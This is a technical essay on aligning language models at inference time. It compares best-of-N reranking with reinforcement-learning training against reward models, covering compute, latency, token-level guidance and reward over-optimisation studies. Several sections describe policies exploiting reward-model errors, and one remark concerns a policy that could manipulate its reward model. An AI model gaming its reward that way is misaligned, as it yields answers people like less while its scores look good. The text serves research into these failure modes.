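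If compute is roughly proportional to parameters times drafts, best-of-16 at 13 billion parameters uses slightly more compute than one answer at 175 billion. Since the smaller model with 16 drafts was still an efficient combination, its selected answer must have scored higher than the larger model's single answer. The comparison didn't include policies trained by reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show whether a large policy trained that way would have been a better use of compute.

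This undermines the assumption of equal quality, but it doesn't refute the compute argument. Best-of-64 was better than the trained policy and used at least 64 times as much compute per question. A fair comparison would use the smallest number of drafts at which reranking is as good as training. If 4 drafts would have matched PPO, training reduced compute per question by much less than the comparison with 64 suggests.

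### A shortcut through KL divergence

We could try to estimate that N without an experiment by comparing how far each method moves the policy. By the formula for best-of-N, 1,000 drafts correspond to a KL divergence of about 6 nats from the reference policy, and 60,000 drafts to about 10. If reinforcement learning has moved a policy 10 nats, this argument implies that we would need 60,000 drafts per query to match it. At 20 nats we would need more than a billion, which would make reranking impractical as a substitute for training.

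The numbers are right, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because two policies with the same KL divergence from the reference needn't be equally good. KL divergence includes every change in the distribution, even those that don't improve quality. Suppose the reference policy opens one support reply in 148 with "Thank you for contacting us", and training makes the policy open every reply that way while leaving the rest unchanged. That alone adds 5 nats. Best-of-N reaches 5 nats at about 400 drafts, so the argument would imply that always using a stock greeting is as good as choosing the best of 400 replies.

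Policies trained by reinforcement learning do make many such changes. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-N for a similar improvement, and they warn against using KL to compare the two methods. The WebGPT result is also hard to reconcile with the argument. Best-of-64 moves at most 3.2 nats from the reference, yet people preferred its answers to the trained policy's.

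Gao and colleagues generated 60,000 drafts to check whether a curve fitted to results with up to 1,000 drafts also predicted results with more. Sun and colleagues cite this work, among others, when they write that between 1,000 and 60,000 drafts may be necessary to compete with the best training methods. But Gao and colleagues didn't need 60,000 drafts to match a trained policy. The only reliable way to find how many drafts are needed for that is to compare the quality of the answers.

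### How many drafts one trained sample is worth

Bhatnagar made that comparison for pictures. The base model was Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and the trained model was a public version of it after reinforcement learning with an automatic reward. The reward checks whether a picture contains the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions, so it is more a verifier than a model of taste. The study used 398 new prompts and counted a picture as correct only if two automatic judges, neither of them the reward, passed it. With one picture per prompt, the base model was correct on 41.2% of prompts and the trained model on 68.0%.

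The study defines an exchange rate, the smallest N at which best-of-N from the base model is correct as often as one picture from the trained model. With a perfect critic, which finds a correct picture whenever the base model has drawn one, the exchange rate was 7.5. Bhatnagar also tested a critic that a company could deploy, a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters that was asked whether each picture showed what the prompt described. With this critic, best-of-16 was correct for 58.8% of prompts and best-of-32 for only 60.3%, still below the trained model, so the exchange rate was above 32, the largest N tested.

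Most of that shortfall came from the critic choosing badly. The 16 pictures included a correct one for 75.6% of prompts, but the critic often chose an incorrect one. In a second task, the pictures had to contain a given text, which a text-recognition program could check reliably, and fewer than six pictures were enough to match the trained model.

One comparison in the study closely matches the choice between distilling and reranking because it uses the same scorer for both. On the 258 prompts with objects that the training reward could recognise, a single picture from the base model was correct 27.2% of the time. Using the training reward to pick the best of 16 raised this to 43.2%, while a single picture from the model trained on that reward reached 54.6%. This is the reverse of the WebGPT result. A likely reason is that errors in the reward partly average out over a long training run,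 whereas reranking selects the picture with the highest score, which favours pictures whose scores are too high.

The result also depends heavily on the judge. Best-of-16 was 9.3 percentage points behind the trained model in the main test, but 5.5 and 6.5 points behind in two checks where people judged the pictures. On the pictures from the first check, the gap was 10.8 points with an automatic judge built like the training reward, and there was no gap with one built like the critic. The judge built like the training reward rejected 21% of the correct pictures from best-of-16 but only 10% of the correct ones from the trained model. The judge built like the critic accepted 35% of the wrong pictures the critic chose, compared with 19% of the trained model's wrong pictures. Much of the literature on language models compares methods by the score of a single reward model or AI judge, and I expect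 similar distortions there.

An average exchange rate hides large differences between prompts. About a fifth of the prompts asked for a position, such as one object to the left of another. On these, a person looking through 8 base pictures found a correct one for only 52% of prompts, while a single picture from the trained model was correct for 92%. On all the others, about 3 base pictures were enough for a person to match the trained model, and best-of-16 with the vision-language critic did about as well too. (Only one person looked through each set of base pictures, in order, which may have favoured the base model a little.)

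Some arithmetic explains why the difficult prompts matter so much. If the base model succeeds on a prompt with probability p, at least one of N independent drafts is correct with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N

If the base model's chance p of writing a correct draft were 41.2% on every prompt, a little over two drafts would match the trained model's 68%. The measured number is more than three times higher because the base model succeeds easily on some prompts and almost never on others. Training can make a correct answer common even where p is one in 500, whereas sampling there takes about 570 drafts for a 68% chance of a correct one, which the critic must then pick out.

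Bhatnagar found 20 prompts that the trained model solved within 128 tries and the base model did not. With 1,024 tries, the base model solved half of them. Most of the rest combined a position with unusual colours, such as a green laptop to the left of a pink pizza. The base model also solved 3 prompts within 128 tries that the trained model did not.

Using the vision-language model as a critic to choose among 16 pictures still raised the trained model from 68.0% to 77.8%. Combining training with reranking gained little in WebGPT, possibly because Nakano and colleagues reranked with the same reward model they had trained on. Bhatnagar used a separate critic, which could catch errors the training reward had missed. Neither study isolated this cause.

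I wouldn't use 7.5 or this study's other numbers to plan a support desk. The study's prompts follow the templates used in training, and a support reply has no simple test of correctness. The dependence on the critic and on prompt difficulty seems more likely to carry over to text.

### Stopping weak drafts early

Reranking would take less compute if the system didn't have to finish every draft. Sun and colleagues noticed that reward models' scores on partial drafts often show early which ones are going badly, even though the models were trained only on complete answers. In one example, the request was for help hacking into a bank account. A draft that began with a refusal scored 2.92 when partial and 8.19 when complete. Another, which began to explain how hackers work, scored −1.88 when partial and −0.50 when complete.

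Speculative rejection starts far more drafts than the GPU has memory to finish. When memory is nearly full, the reward model scores the unfinished drafts, and the system drops a fixed fraction of them, often half, starting with the lowest scores. The rest continue until memory fills again, and the system finally returns the finished draft with the highest score. In one test with 1,000 drafts, applying the ideal score cut-off after 256 tokens would have saved 85.5% of the tokens without losing the highest-scoring draft. A real system can't know that cut-off in advance, so the method drops a fixed fraction instead.

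On a set of general instructions, one GPU running speculative rejection reached rewards for which ordinary best-of-N needed between 16 and 32 GPUs. GPT-4-Turbo also compared the answers with those from best-of-120. It preferred speculative rejection 69.4% of the time with the base model Mistral 7B and 73.6% with the base model Llama 3 8B, but only 55.5% with Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had already been through preference training. The Instruct model tends to write shorter answers, which leaves fewer opportunities to reject drafts. Extra drafts also improved its answers little, since ordinary best-of-3,840 beat best-of-120 only 53.4% of the time.

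This is a good answer to the claim that very large values of N take too much compute, but it helps a provider that wants 16 drafts much less. The savings are relative to a baseline that starts at 120 drafts, and the method still occupies a whole GPU for one query. It rejects drafts only when memory runs short, so a GPU with room for 120 would run all 16 to the end, as it would without the method.

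A simpler version could drop weak drafts at fixed points. If that removed three quarters of the compute needed to write 16 drafts, the extra compute in the earlier illustration would fall from 16.6g to 4.6g, ignoring the additional scoring. The break-even volume would rise from 600,000 messages to about 2.2 million. That is a big change for a support desk, but a large chatbot would still reach it in a few days.

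Early stopping can also discard the best draft. Bhatnagar tried it on pictures, using a rule chosen on a separate set of prompts. On those prompts, the rule did 1.2 percentage points worse than finishing all 16 drafts. On the test prompts, it did 7.2 points worse, and no setting matched the trained model.

### When the extra drafts are worth buying

We can now put quality into the formula. Let v be the value per query of the better answers that reranking provides, compared with a single draft from the trained policy, in the same units as g. The break-even volume becomes

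Q = C / ( (N − 1)g + N s − v )

If v is larger than the extra cost of reranking, training never breaks even, however many queries arrive. If the trained policy gives better answers, as it does on Bhatnagar's position prompts, v is negative and training breaks even sooner.

Suppose a reply costs the internet provider a tenth of a cent. Best-of-16 then adds 1.66 cents per message. If it prevented one more 20-dollar mistake in every thousand messages, it would save 2 cents per message and be worth its cost at any volume. If it prevented only one in ten thousand, it would save a fifth of a cent per message, and a busy support desk would do better to train the policy than to keep reranking.

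All of this depends on a critic that gives low scores to drafts with expensive mistakes. The provider's reward model scored the draft with the unauthorised refund promise higher, so reranking with it would make that mistake more frequent and v negative. For such errors, the money would be much better spent on a verifier with access to the refund rules than on 15 more drafts scored for likeability.

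The compute argument is therefore strongest for products such as general chat, which handle very many queries and where a slightly worse answer does little harm. Few users would notice the difference between a good answer and the best of 16, but the developer would pay for the extra drafts millions of times a day. The argument is weak for an internal tool that answers a few hundred questions a week about contracts or medical records. At 300 questions a week, the tool would take almost 40 years to reach the illustrative break-even volume of 600,000, and a single error can cost more than a year of extra drafts.

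A provider could train the policy, answer most customers with a single draft and rerank only disputes about money. If those disputes make up 5% of messages, reranking adds an average of 0.83g per message, compared with 16.6g if every message were reranked.

Some developers can't train the policy because they can't change the model's weights. Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, point out that outsiders can use many of the best models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and Claude Opus 4.7, only through an interface that returns text. For a company renting such a model, C is effectively infinite, and sampling responses and selecting among them is one of the few ways to apply its own preferences.

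Their own method draws N answers and uses a preference model to compare them in pairs. It then picks from a mixture of answers that, according to that model, no other choice would beat more than half the time. On a standard Reddit summarisation dataset, it matched the win rate of a fine-tuned model. But comparing every pair of 16 answers takes 120 comparisons. If writing an answer takes compute g and each comparison takes a tenth of that, judging the answers takes 12g, compared with 16g for writing them.

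## Latency, streaming and the simplicity of shipping one model

Latency, the time a customer waits, can be a reason to write only one draft per message even when a provider has the computing capacity for 16. Sixteen drafts take 16 times the compute of one, but a server can write them in parallel in much less than 16 times the time. The larger problem is that chatbots normally stream their replies, showing each word as the policy produces it, and best-of-N makes that impossible.

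### The wait for the longest draft

In the example of the customer with the double charge, we assume for illustration that the policy takes 0.3 seconds to read her message and then writes 25 tokens a second. We also assume that drafts average 200 tokens, the longest of the 16 has 380, and scoring takes half a second.

| Design | First word on screen | Reply complete |
|---|---|---|
| One draft, streamed | 0.3 s | 8.3 s |
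| One draft, scored before sending | 8.8 s | 8.8 s |
| 16 drafts in parallel | 16.0 s | 16.0 s |
| 16 drafts, four at a time | about 33 s | about 33 s |

The customer notices the delay in the middle column rather than the one in the last column, where reranking looks about twice as slow as streaming. A 200-token reply is about 150 words and takes nearly 40 seconds to read. Streamed text arrives faster than she can read it, so she finishes about 40 seconds after sending her message. With 16 parallel drafts, she can't start reading for 16 seconds, so she finishes almost 16 seconds later than she would with streaming.

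Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, give three reasons why a larger batch of drafts takes longer. If the server is full, some drafts queue. The batch isn't complete until its longest draft is, and the longest draft tends to be longer in a larger batch. Each extra draft also slows the others slightly, though negligibly when the number of drafts, N, is small compared with everything else the server is generating. Other customers' traffic adds delay that the provider can't predict from N.

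The provider could stop waiting once, say, 12 of the 16 drafts are complete, but this would favour short replies regardless of how the reward model scores them.

### Why the score comes too late

The second row of the table shows that the problem doesn't depend on having many drafts. A reward model trained on finished answers can score a reply only after its last token, and by then a streaming system has already shown everything before it. If the provider streamed the first of 16 drafts and a different one later got the highest score, the customer would see her reply replaced, and she might already have read a refund promise that the company then withdrew.

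Training the policy against the reward model avoids this because the scoring happens before deployment. The first token the customer sees already comes from the improved distribution. Speculative rejection doesn't help here, because it drops weak drafts early but still returns the winner only at the end. (Some safety classifiers do check text as it streams, but they only have to decide when to stop it.)

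### Scoring every token

The obvious repair is to bring the reward model in while the policy is writing. ARGS (Alignment as Reward-Guided Search), a method from 2024, does so at every token. The reference policy proposes its most likely next tokens, the reward model scores the text so far with each candidate added, and the system computes

score(token) = log π_ref(token | text so far) + w × r(text so far + token)

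The weight w determines how much the reward counts. The system picks the token with the highest total, or samples in proportion to the exponentials of the totals. Neither model needs further training. The system can show each token immediately because it never revises one.

Suppose the reply so far is "I'm sorry about the double charge. I", and the policy gives "can" a probability of 0.6 and "will" 0.2, a difference of 1.1 in log probability. With w = 0.5, "will" ranks higher if the reward model scores its fragment more than 2.2 points above the other. But neither fragment shows whether an unauthorised refund comes next, and the reward model wasn't trained on text that breaks off there.

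*A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is a flaw in the training objective itself. The loss contains only the scores of finished answers, so a reward model can minimise it perfectly while giving any values to fragments. In the paper's extreme example, the model scores every finished answer correctly and every fragment as zero. The reward term is then the same for all candidates until the last token, so the system writes almost exactly what the reference policy would have written, despite consulting the reward model at every step.

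Real reward models aren't that bad. Speculative rejection works because partial scores often identify drafts that are going wrong. But it compares long drafts that have already diverged, and it only has to avoid discarding the best one. ARGS has to compare fragments that differ only in their last token. It does this at every position, and a bad choice early on affects everything after it.

In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran ARGS with two 8-billion-parameter policies, Qwen3-8B and Llama3-8B-Instruct. ARGS raised the average reward in all four of their main settings, for example from 2.76 to 3.23 with Qwen on a dialogue dataset, though they used the same reward model to guide and score the replies. They chose a guidance weight of w = 0.5 for their main experiments. At higher weights, up to 2, the reward kept rising, but GPT-4 rated the guided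 reply at least as good as an unguided one in fewer than 40% of comparisons. They suggest that ARGS needs a low weight because scores on partial replies are less accurate and more variable.

### Training on partial answers

To fix this, Rashid and colleagues train the reward model on partial answers as well as complete ones. For every length i, they cut both answers in each preference pair after i tokens and apply the usual loss to the two beginnings, treating the beginning of the preferred answer as the preferred one.

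With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, this makes σ of the difference between two fragments' scores equal to the probability that an answer starting with the first would beat one starting with the second. A fragment that usually leads to good answers gets a high score even if it contains nothing useful yet.

Token-by-token guidance is still not equivalent to training the policy. Sampling exactly from π* token by token is impractical, as explained earlier. Rashid and colleagues show that their rule instead gives next-token probabilities proportional to a ratio of two optimal policies, one for the first i tokens of an answer and one for the first i − 1. These policies are optimal for different problems, and they don't combine into a single policy over whole answers. The researchers accept this because the rule is practical to compute, and they report results similar to those of PPO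 and DPO.

A later comparison is much less favourable. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, tested several methods on 3-billion-parameter models, using 1,024 prompts and separate scores for helpfulness and harmfulness. With a Llama model, and with other reward models as judges, every token-level method, including the one trained on partial answers, produced less helpful but also less harmful answers than the fine-tuned model it started from. Best-of-N gave the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness among methods that left the weights unchanged, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning did better still.

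Chittepu and colleagues blame the inherited labels. Suppose a labeller rejected a support reply because its last sentence promised a refund. Its first three sentences may have been better than those of the preferred reply, but training on partial answers marks them as worse. In theory, such errors average out with enough data, but real datasets contain only a few answers per prompt.

The strongest token-level method in their GPT-judged tests used a value model, which learns from the policy's own samples and so needs no inherited labels. That suits this job better, but it isn't reliable either. Wang and colleagues found that a value model helped Qwen3-8B but hardly changed Llama3-8B-Instruct, where the best gain in a follow-up test was 0.06 points. Doubling the value model's training data made no difference.

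### Fourteen seconds per prompt

Token-level guidance also slows generation. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, ARGS took an average of 14.05 seconds per prompt. The policies and reward models in their main experiments had about 8 billion parameters each and ran on 80 GB A100 GPUs. The reward model scored ten candidates for every token, or 1,280 for their example reply of 128 tokens. The time varies a lot with the set-up. On 50 prompts from one of their tests, ARGS took 29.5 seconds with ten candidates and 54.7 seconds with 20.

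These times are for complete replies, and the customer could start reading almost immediately. If the average reply had 128 tokens, a 14-second reply would arrive at about nine tokens a second, still faster than most people read. A 29.5-second reply would arrive at a little over three words a second, and a quick reader would have to wait for it. Better software could probably speed this up, since research code is rarely as fast as a commercial service. For a support desk, the uneven quality of the guidance seems a stronger objection than the 14 seconds.

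### One set of weights

Distillation would simplify the product even if scoring were instantaneous, because it leaves only one set of weights to serve, version, test, license and release. Keeping the reward model at inference time adds a second set, plus the software that connects the two models.

Each item on that list takes work. During an upgrade, the provider may have two versions of each model in service, which makes four combinations to test. It has to decide whether the assistant should stop replying or send unscored replies when the scorer crashes. The reward model may have its own licence terms. ARGS requires the two models to divide text into the same tokens, so replacing the policy can mean replacing the reward model as well. If the provider released the assistant for download, users would need both models and the selection software to get the same replies.

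The second model also takes up memory. Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, measured this for guard models, which are safety classifiers that screen messages before the assistant answers. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters used 6.5 GB of GPU memory by itself, and adding a guard model of 7 or 8 billion parameters raised the total to 21 to 23 GB. A reward model of that size would need about as much memory as the guard model. The relative increase is much smaller when the policy is large. InstructGPT's reward model would have added only about 3% to the parameters of the largest policy.

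Meyoyan and Del Corro write that separate models increase latency, memory use and operational complexity, but they are university researchers describing production systems in general. The claim that particular companies leave out their reward models for these reasons is inferred from the engineering, not taken from the companies' own statements. OpenAI's WebGPT team cited simplicity for the opposite choice, dropping reinforcement learning and keeping the reranking.

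Meyoyan and Del Corro point out that products commonly run other models alongside the main one to detect jailbreaks, check compliance with policies or filter search results. A provider that already runs three such models has the monitoring and release procedures for a fourth. Simplicity is then a weak reason to rule out a reward model, though it is still a reason to ask what the model would add.

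### Deciding whether to draft again

Jacobson and colleagues try to reduce the wait by drafting replies in at most two batches. The system writes and scores a first batch, records how long that took, and starts a second only if the likely improvement is worth the delay. A slow first batch usually means a busy server or long replies, and both tend to persist for the next few seconds, so the system can predict how long a second batch would take without measuring the server's load directly.

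To compare improvement with delay, they work with quantiles instead of raw rewards, as BOND does. If the best draft so far is at quantile u, the expected gain from N more drafts is

EI(u, N) = N/(N+1) − u + u^(N+1)/(N+1)

Suppose the best of the first eight drafts is at quantile 0.9. Eight more would raise it by 0.032 on average. Suppose also that the provider counts each draft as a loss of 0.001 and each second of waiting as a loss of 0.01. If the first batch took two seconds, the loss from a second batch is 0.008 + 0.02 = 0.028, which is less than the expected gain, so the system drafts again. If the first batch took four seconds, the loss is 0.048 and the system stops. With a best draft at only 0.6, the expected gain is 0.29, and the system would draft again in either case. In practice, it has to estimate the best draft's quantile from the first batch's scores, which reduces the benefit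 somewhat.

The experiments combined real reward scores with simulated delays averaging five seconds before any adjustment for batch size. Jacobson and colleagues converted waiting time into an equivalent number of drafts, added it to the actual number of drafts, and compared their method's total with that of best-of-40 at equal reward. When a second of waiting counted as much as 100 drafts, their total was 28% lower if latency grew in proportion to batch size, and no lower if batch size didn't affect latency. They expect real servers to fall between these two cases, and at the midpoint their total was 2.6% lower. Even this reduction assumes that the first delay predicts the second perfectly.

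The method also does not solve the streaming problem. The customer sees nothing until the first batch is complete and scored, and a second batch can double her wait.

### A scoring head inside the policy

Another way to avoid a second model is to reuse the policy's computation for most of the scoring. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. Meyoyan and Del Corro leave the serving model unchanged and train a small classifier, or head, on these hidden states. The head summarises the tokens within each layer, then combines the layers and outputs a label. Their largest version for the 3-billion-parameter Llama adds 35 million parameters.

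On 2,000 prompts, with the model generating one token for each, the heads raised the average time from 26 milliseconds to between 30 and 40, and memory stayed at 7 GB or less. A separate guard model of 7 or 8 billion parameters raised the time to between 100 and 123 milliseconds. The largest head also detected toxic prompts slightly better than a separate classifier trained for the same dataset. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 84.5, against 82.2 for the classifier. When Meyoyan and Del Corro trained the head on a different dataset, its score fell to 72.9, though several full guard models did worse on that test.

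These heads detect toxic prompts or classify the sentiment of a text. Judging which of two polite support replies is better may be considerably harder, and the results don't show that a small head can do it. If a small head could, the provider would have little more than one model to ship, but would have to retrain the head whenever the policy's weights changed.

In the timeline, however, the head would save at most the half second of scoring, which still leaves a 15.5-second wait for the longest draft. To restore streaming, it would have to score partial drafts well enough to guide generation. The value model that Wang and colleagues tested was a head of this kind, attached to the policy's last layer, and it worked for one of their two policies.

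### Customers who are already waiting

Reasoning models weaken the latency argument in a different way. Their users already wait while the model writes out its working before the visible answer. If the working takes 20 seconds, a streamed answer begins after about 20 seconds. Writing 16 versions of the final answer from the same working would delay the start to about 36 seconds. The extra wait is as long as before, but the product doesn't feel immediate either way.

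The provider could also run several chains of reasoning in parallel, score them before the customer sees anything, and stream the answer that follows from the best one. The customer would then wait for the slowest chain, but not for a finished answer. An ordinary reward model would again be scoring unfinished text, so this design needs a value model or a verifier that can judge the reasoning.

How much this matters depends on the product. A customer in a chat window may give up after 16 seconds of silence. If she emailed the same complaint, the provider could write and score all 16 drafts and reply within a minute, and she would think the service was fast.

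## Distribution shift and the reliability of a retained critic

Even when a provider can afford the compute and the wait for 16 drafts, there is an argument from accuracy for leaving the reward model out of the product:

1. A reward model is reliable on answers similar to those in its training data.
2. Training moves the policy away from those answers.
3. The reward model is therefore less reliable on the final policy's answers than on the reference policy's.
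4. It would therefore make a poor critic at deployment.

The first premise is plausible, and the KL penalty exists partly because of it. The second holds only for a policy that has gone through reward-based training. A provider that skips such training and reranks drafts from the reference policy gives the critic much the same kind of text as the labellers compared. The argument therefore counts against using one reward model to train the policy and then to rank its drafts, but not against reranking instead of training. The last step also needs more support, because a critic can become less accurate and still pick better drafts than random selection would.

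### Policy, prompts and selection

Distribution shift occurs when a model is used on data unlike its training data. The argument covers only shift caused by changes in the policy, but new prompts can also cause it for a reward model, and so does picking the highest-scoring output.

| Shift | While training the policy | While reranking for customers |
|---|---|---|
| In the policy | Grows as training continues | Absent with the reference policy, present with a trained one |
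| In the prompts | Small if the training prompts resemble the labelled ones | Appears whenever customers ask something new |
| From selecting high scores | Builds up over many updates | Grows with the number of drafts |

Selection causes trouble even if the policy and the prompts stay exactly as they were. Suppose a draft's score is its true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed around zero with a variance of 1. The best of 16 drafts then has an average score of 2.5 but an average quality of only 1.25. The other half of its lead is luck. Gao and colleagues give the general rule for normal noise:

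real share of the lead = Var(quality) / ( Var(quality) + Var(noise) )

Noise of this kind makes the winner's score too high, but it never makes reranking harmful, because quality still rises with the score, only more slowly. Quality falls only if the reward model makes systematic errors on unusual answers. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher well past the length at which people stop liking them. Gao and colleagues had seen this in other experiments, where optimised policies wrote very long answers even when people would have preferred short ones.

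### Measuring over-optimisation

Detecting a small fall in quality takes many human labels, so in 2022 Gao and colleagues replaced the labellers with a model. They used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its score, the "gold" reward, as the truth. The model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold reward as preferred. The team held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train weaker "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-N, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

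The proxy score kept rising. The gold reward rose at first, levelled off and then fell, which is over-optimisation. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold reward gained was

best-of-N: R(d) = d (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (α − β log d)

α describes the initial benefit of optimising, and β describes how fast the proxy's errors reduce it. For best-of-N, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4 nats, which corresponds to about 150 drafts. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls more gently.

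The best-of-N formula passed its test at 60,000 drafts. As the proxies grew, β fell smoothly, so larger reward models withstood more optimisation.

Reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-N, so the two methods are easier to compare on a plot of gold reward against proxy score, where they look much more alike. Early on, reinforcement learning had to raise the proxy score further for the same gain in gold reward, but it eventually reached a higher peak. This is some evidence for distillation, since training can get more true quality out of an imperfect reward model than reranking can if developers stop at the right time.

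It is hard to know when to stop optimizing, and the KL penalty helped less than its popularity suggests. The penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given KL distance from the initial policy, but it did not measurably improve the gold reward. Its effect on the gold reward was the same as stopping earlier. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

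A more capable policy began to over-optimise at about the same point as a less capable one, at least at these sizes. With a 12-million-parameter proxy, gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for the 6-billion-parameter policy as for the 1.2-billion-parameter one, although the larger policy gained less from optimisation because it started out better.

The gold reward is itself the score of a model from the same family as the proxies, so the proxies may share some of that model's errors, and the experiment can't detect those. Gao and colleagues also expected their curves to break down for a policy that could actively manipulate its reward model, which their policies could not do.

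### How much optimisation the labels support

The number of labels matters as well as the size of the reward model. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, Gao and colleagues' proxies hardly beat chance at any size. More data helped after that, but they found no clean law for it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one in September. In their theory, the highest possible gain in gold reward is roughly

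σ √( 2 min{ K, log(pM) } )

where σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward, K the KL divergence in nats, M the number of comparisons, and p the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

The K part limits the gain from any selection. For best-of-16, K is at most 1.84 nats, which caps the gain at 1.92σ. This cap is fairly tight, since the best of 16 independent normal draws is on average 1.77σ above the mean. The log(pM) part limits what can be learned from the labels, because M comparisons cover at most 2M different answers and contain no information about the rest. Once K exceeds log(pM), the labels can't guide any further improvement, so the formula levels off. It therefore describes the best attainable gain, not the fall that Gao and colleagues measured.

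Aouad and colleagues tested the data part with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies with between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-N reached with up to 8,192 drafts. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, log M explained 99.0%, √M 80.3% and M 57.1%, so the results are only weak evidence for one logarithmic law over the other. When label noise reversed about a third of the comparisons, √(log M) explained between 94.7% and 96.3% of the variation, and log M fit very slightly better for the smallest proxy.

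Either way, returns diminish quickly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%. The team used 300 pairs per prompt, so the number of prompts also rose from 2 to 1,000, and some of the benefit may come from the variety of prompts rather than the number of labels. They also didn't train any policies, but imitated reinforcement learning by reweighting a fixed pool of answers according to the formula for π*.

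The law implies that new labels justify a little more optimisation, through either training or more drafts. The provider can't use it to calculate how much more, because nobody knows p for a real support desk.

### The same errors inside the policy

The policy learns the reward model's errors during training, so leaving the reward model out of the product doesn't remove them. Late in training, the policy's answers differ from the labelled answers the reward model was trained on, but every update still depends on the reward model's scores. For example, if the reward model scores refund promises too highly, the policy learns to make them. A developer who distrusts the reward model's scores for the final policy's answers has the same reason to distrust the last part of the training run that produced that policy.

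Distillation lets the provider test the finished policy for errors before any customer uses it. If the reference policy makes some mistake in one draft per thousand, and the reward model always gives that draft the top score, best-of-16 would include the mistake in about 1.6% of replies. A policy trained long enough against the same reward model might make it in most replies. This is much worse if nobody checks, but an engineer who read 20 replies would notice it.

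That advantage is smaller than it looks, because the provider can also test the reranked system before release. A sample of 300 reranked replies would have about a 99% chance of including the mistake. The important difference is on messages unlike any in the test. For each such message, a reranker picks the highest-scoring of 16 drafts, which can favor drafts that the reward model overrates. The trained policy still has its good and bad habits on these messages, but its replies are not selected by the reward model's scores.

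### Refreshing the reward model between rounds

Developers can also update the reward model during training. They pause, ask labellers to compare answers from the current policy, retrain the reward model with the new labels and continue. The reward model then learns from recent examples of the text it must score, including any answers that exploit its errors.

Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula for reinforcement learning. Split a total distance d into k rounds of d/k, with a new reward model for each. If the constants stay the same and the gains add up, the total becomes

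R(d) = d (α − β log d + β log k)

Refreshing the reward model over k rounds therefore adds βd log k. Four rounds instead of one add about 1.4βd, and 16 rounds would add only twice as much as four. All of the benefit comes from the β term, which mostly reflects errors on unfamiliar answers. Fresh labels from the new policy don't reduce the ordinary noise that affected the reward model from the start. Gao and colleagues didn't test this calculation, and it must fail for very large k because it implies that the gain grows without limit.

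The same repair works for a retained critic. After the final round of training, the provider can collect one more set of comparisons on answers from the policy it will deploy, and retrain the reward model on them. This largely removes the distribution shift caused by changes in the policy, so the third step of the argument mostly no longer applies. But a developer who plans to discard the reward model has no reason to pay for those labels. The reward model left over from training is then one round out of date, which may partly explain why it looks like a poor candidate for deployment.

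### Reranking a policy with the reward model that trained it

Even without distribution shift in the policy, using the same score a second time helps less. Suppose training worked perfectly and one draft from the trained policy is equivalent to the best of 16 from the reference policy. Ranking 16 of the trained policy's drafts with the same reward model is then equivalent to best-of-256 from the reference policy, because applying best-of-N twice gives best-of-N².

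By the best-of-N formula, the first best-of-16 step takes the policy 1.84 nats from the reference, and the second takes it to 4.55 nats. The corresponding values of d, the square root of this distance, are 1.35 and 2.13.

| Step | Change in gold reward | With α = 1, β = 0.25 | With α = 1, β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training to match best-of-16 | 1.35α − 1.84β | +0.90 | +0.80 |
| Reranking 16 trained drafts | 0.78α − 2.71β | +0.10 | −0.04 |

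Reranking the trained policy's answers gives a little over half the benefit of the first step, training, and does about one and a half times the damage. With a slightly worse reward model, reranking makes the answers worse. These values of α and β are invented, but the pattern holds for any pair. Reranking the trained policy's answers helps only if α is more than about 3.5 times β, whereas training helps as long as α is more than about 1.4 times β.

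Real training often makes a policy's drafts more alike as well, unless the training objective prepares the policy for reranking. If quality and noise both had a variance of 1 before training, half of a draft's lead in score reflected quality. If training then cuts the variance in quality to 0.25 and leaves the noise unchanged, only a fifth of the lead reflects quality, even though the reward model is the same. Both effects fit WebGPT's finding that reranking added little after reinforcement learning with the same reward model.

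Neither effect is a reason to avoid a separate critic, which could still give very different scores to drafts that the original reward model scores almost equally.

### Is best-of-N a good way to use an imperfect critic?

So far we have assumed that a retained critic picks the highest-scoring draft. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) asked whether another rule would do better with the same drafts and scores. They measured the reward model's error by ε, the square root of its average squared error on answers from the reference policy. They judged each rule by how far the expected true reward of its final answer falls short of that of a good comparison policy.

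Best-of-N can fall short of the comparison policy for two reasons. With few drafts, none may be good. This shortfall shrinks roughly as C/N, where C measures how rarely the reference policy produces the comparison policy's likely answers. As N grows, the selected answer is more likely to be one that the reward model overrates. Best-of-N can make an answer at most N times as likely as it was under the reference policy, so the reward model's average squared error on selected answers can be up to N times its average under the reference policy, ε². The resulting shortfall can therefore grow with N, to as much as ε√N.

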